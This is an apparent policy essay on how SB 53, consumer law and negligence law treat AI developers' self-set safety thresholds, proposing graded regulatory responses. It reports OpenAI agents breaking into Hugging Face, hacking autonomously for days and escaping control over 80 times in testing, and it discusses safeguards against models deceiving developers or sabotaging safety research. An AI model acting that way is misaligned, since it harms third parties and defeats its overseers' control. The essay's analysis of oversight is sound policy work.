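Suppose a developer regularly tests how many dangerous requests its safeguards block, and promises to keep that share above a certain figure. If it promises 90%, it will fall short about once in 20 years. If it promises 98%, it will fall short about once in 2 years. With a $1 million penalty each time, the expected cost per year is:

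- Loose promise: $1 million ÷ 20 = $50,000
- Strict promise: $1 million ÷ 2 = $500,000

The safeguards are identical in both cases, and the developer pays ten times as much only because it promised more. Its lawyers would therefore probably advise it to promise 90%.

A legal minimum would limit how low the developer could set its promise. Suppose the law requires a promise of at least 95%, which the developer would miss once in 5 years. The cheapest lawful promise would then cost $200,000 a year, but promising 98% would still cost $300,000 more.

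The incentive reverses if the state penalises only results below the legal minimum. The developer can then use 98% as a warning level, as Network Rail does with its alcohol limit. If investigating those warnings means results fall below 95% only once in 10 years, the expected penalty drops from $200,000 a year to $100,000. The stricter constraint then saves the developer money if the investigations cost less than $100,000 a year.

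Where nobody can agree on a minimum, the law could penalise concealment and inaction instead. A developer that promptly reported and fixed each problem would pay only for that work. At $40,000 per investigation, the strict promise would cost $20,000 a year and the loose one $2,000. The developer would still save money by promising less, but the saving would be much smaller than before.

The penalty for concealment has to be large, though. Suppose fixing a problem would delay a release at a cost of $10 million, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that someone would discover a cover-up. Honesty is cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeds $50 million. Legislators cut the maximum fine under California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to California State Assembly staff. A scandal could cost the company much more, but the fine alone would not deter a cover-up.

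Making violations easier to discover would also help. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

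But crossing a threshold is not in itself an incident that a developer must report. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a "critical safety incident" involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state might learn of a crossing from the developer's risk summaries, but the developer writes those itself.

### How a voluntary threshold becomes binding

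#### Breaking one's own framework

The most direct way to penalize a developer for breaking its own framework is through SB 53, though only the attorney general can sue. The Act excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A developer that honestly misreads its framework could therefore still violate the Act, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

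The first prominent accusation came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

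OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

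The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California does not appear to have announced any finding on the allegation. A court ruling on it would first have to decide what OpenAI's own sentence meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Legislators could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks, so that a developer could not protect itself by drafting vaguely.

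The case also showed a drawback of classifying models cautiously. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had classed Codex as High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it could fully automate cyberattacks. If a cautious classification leads to legal trouble, another developer may wait for proof before it admits that a model has reached a threshold.

A second accusation followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether they had.

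Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and those used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. But he argued that models which hacked for days on their own clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said Codex lacked. These are outsiders' readings of the framework, so they raise a serious question about compliance but don't prove a breach.

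#### Misleading the public

Consumer-protection law can make a promise enforceable even without a law on AI. Even if a company is free to leave out a safeguard, it can't falsely tell customers that it has one. The US Federal Trade Commission has long used this principle against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Britain also bans companies from misleading consumers about a product or its seller, and its competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

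On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under laws of this general kind. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. In September, he had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

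The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

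Those other remedies may be stronger. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California has yet to prove its claims in court. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

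Consumer law still leaves a developer free to promise less. It is also poorly suited to enforcing some safety commitments, because a false claim usually breaks the law only if it could influence customers. Few people choose a chatbot based on the company's threshold for biological weapons, and the victims of an attack may not be its customers.

#### Failing to take reasonable care

Someone harmed by a model could sue the developer for negligence and cite the crossed threshold as evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American and English courts generally treat a company's internal rules as relevant evidence but not as the legal standard.

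In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge let the jury treat the store's own manual as a measure of ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. It reasoned that if companies' manuals didn't set the legal standard, they would be freer to adopt the best practices without turning them into legal duties. England's Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Esdale v. Dover District Council* (2010). A path did not meet the council's own repair policy, but the legal question was whether the path was reasonably safe.

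These rulings should partly ease the fear that a strict internal figure will become the standard of care, a fear some nuclear operators had about dose constraints. But a jury may still think poorly of a company that ignored its own rule.

Negligence law also gives developers a reason not to set their thresholds too loosely, because following a careless rule is no defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can fall behind what reasonable care requires. A court could reason the same way about AI developers whose thresholds were all lax.

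However, a claimant can normally sue for negligence only after suffering harm, and must show that the developer's carelessness caused it. It is still largely unclear how courts would treat a threshold for catastrophic risk. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI contains two negligence counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, but it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users.

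### Matching the response to the problem

Other industries rarely treat the first crossing of a constraint as an offence. Exceeding a radiation dose constraint usually leads to an investigation, a reactor operator that can't meet an operating condition must follow a permitted remedy or shut down, and a bank that uses its capital buffers faces automatic limits on dividends. An AI law could combine these responses as follows.

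| What has happened | What the developer must do | Who can end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard falls below the developer's own figure, but stays above any legal minimum | Investigate, correct the problem and keep a record | No restriction yet |
| A model reaches a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready | Tell the regulator, limit work on the model and finish the safeguards by a fixed date | The developer, after an outside check |
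| The developer misses that date | Stop adding users and stop using the model to build its successor | The regulator |
| The model escapes control, or its risk exceeds a legal limit | Shut the model down | The regulator, after reviewing new evidence |

The first response to a crossing carries no fine, so a developer loses little by setting a strict constraint. If the developer crossed it many times in a year, the regulator could order an outside review, much as bank supervisors act on repeated exceptions. Fines would apply to a developer that hid a crossing or failed to take the required action.

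The third response should be automatic. Otherwise, managers would have to choose a costly restriction while competitors moved ahead, and a regulator might spend months in court trying to impose one. When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra was Critical, it paused the work that didn't meet its new controls. This resembles the second response, except that OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when to resume.

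A sudden shutdown can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the model to detect intruders in its network. The developer could reduce this danger by keeping an older, safer model available. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to impose any restrictions before release.

All of these responses depend on someone noticing the problem. By OpenAI's own account, which California's complaint repeats, the company learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other companies' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a law would set a minimum that developers couldn't remove by editing their own frameworks.

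### Who may loosen a constraint?

SB 53 lets a developer loosen its own constraint without anyone else's approval. The framework has to describe how the developer updates it, but the Act doesn't specify who inside the company must agree to a change. It also doesn't settle whether the old version still binds the company during the 30 days it has to publish the change. A developer could conceivably relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later.

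A developer can also loosen a rule by reinterpreting it. OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in the safety report it released with the model. Even if OpenAI had always intended that reading, outsiders had no chance to challenge it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule first.

A better rule would let a developer tighten a constraint immediately but require 60 days' public notice before loosening one or interpreting it more permissively. A board committee, rather than the managers responsible for the release, would have to approve either change. Any model already in final testing would remain subject to the old constraint. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have relaxed its Critical threshold for Astra in the few weeks between first suspecting that the model had reached it and releasing the model.

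Sometimes a developer will have a good reason to change a constraint sooner. It may discover that a required test is faulty, or that a safeguard blocks doctors from getting urgent information. The regulator could approve the earlier change if the developer published its evidence. If no regulator can judge the evidence, an independent evaluator could, but the developer shouldn't be able to choose a lenient one.

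Making constraints hard to loosen also discourages developers from tightening them. A company might want to try a 98% figure for six months but decide against it if it couldn't easily return to 95%. It could instead announce the stricter figure as a trial with a fixed end date, as long as the trial didn't end during the final testing of a new model. Where the law sets no minimum below the developer's figure, the notice period would have to provide more of the protection.
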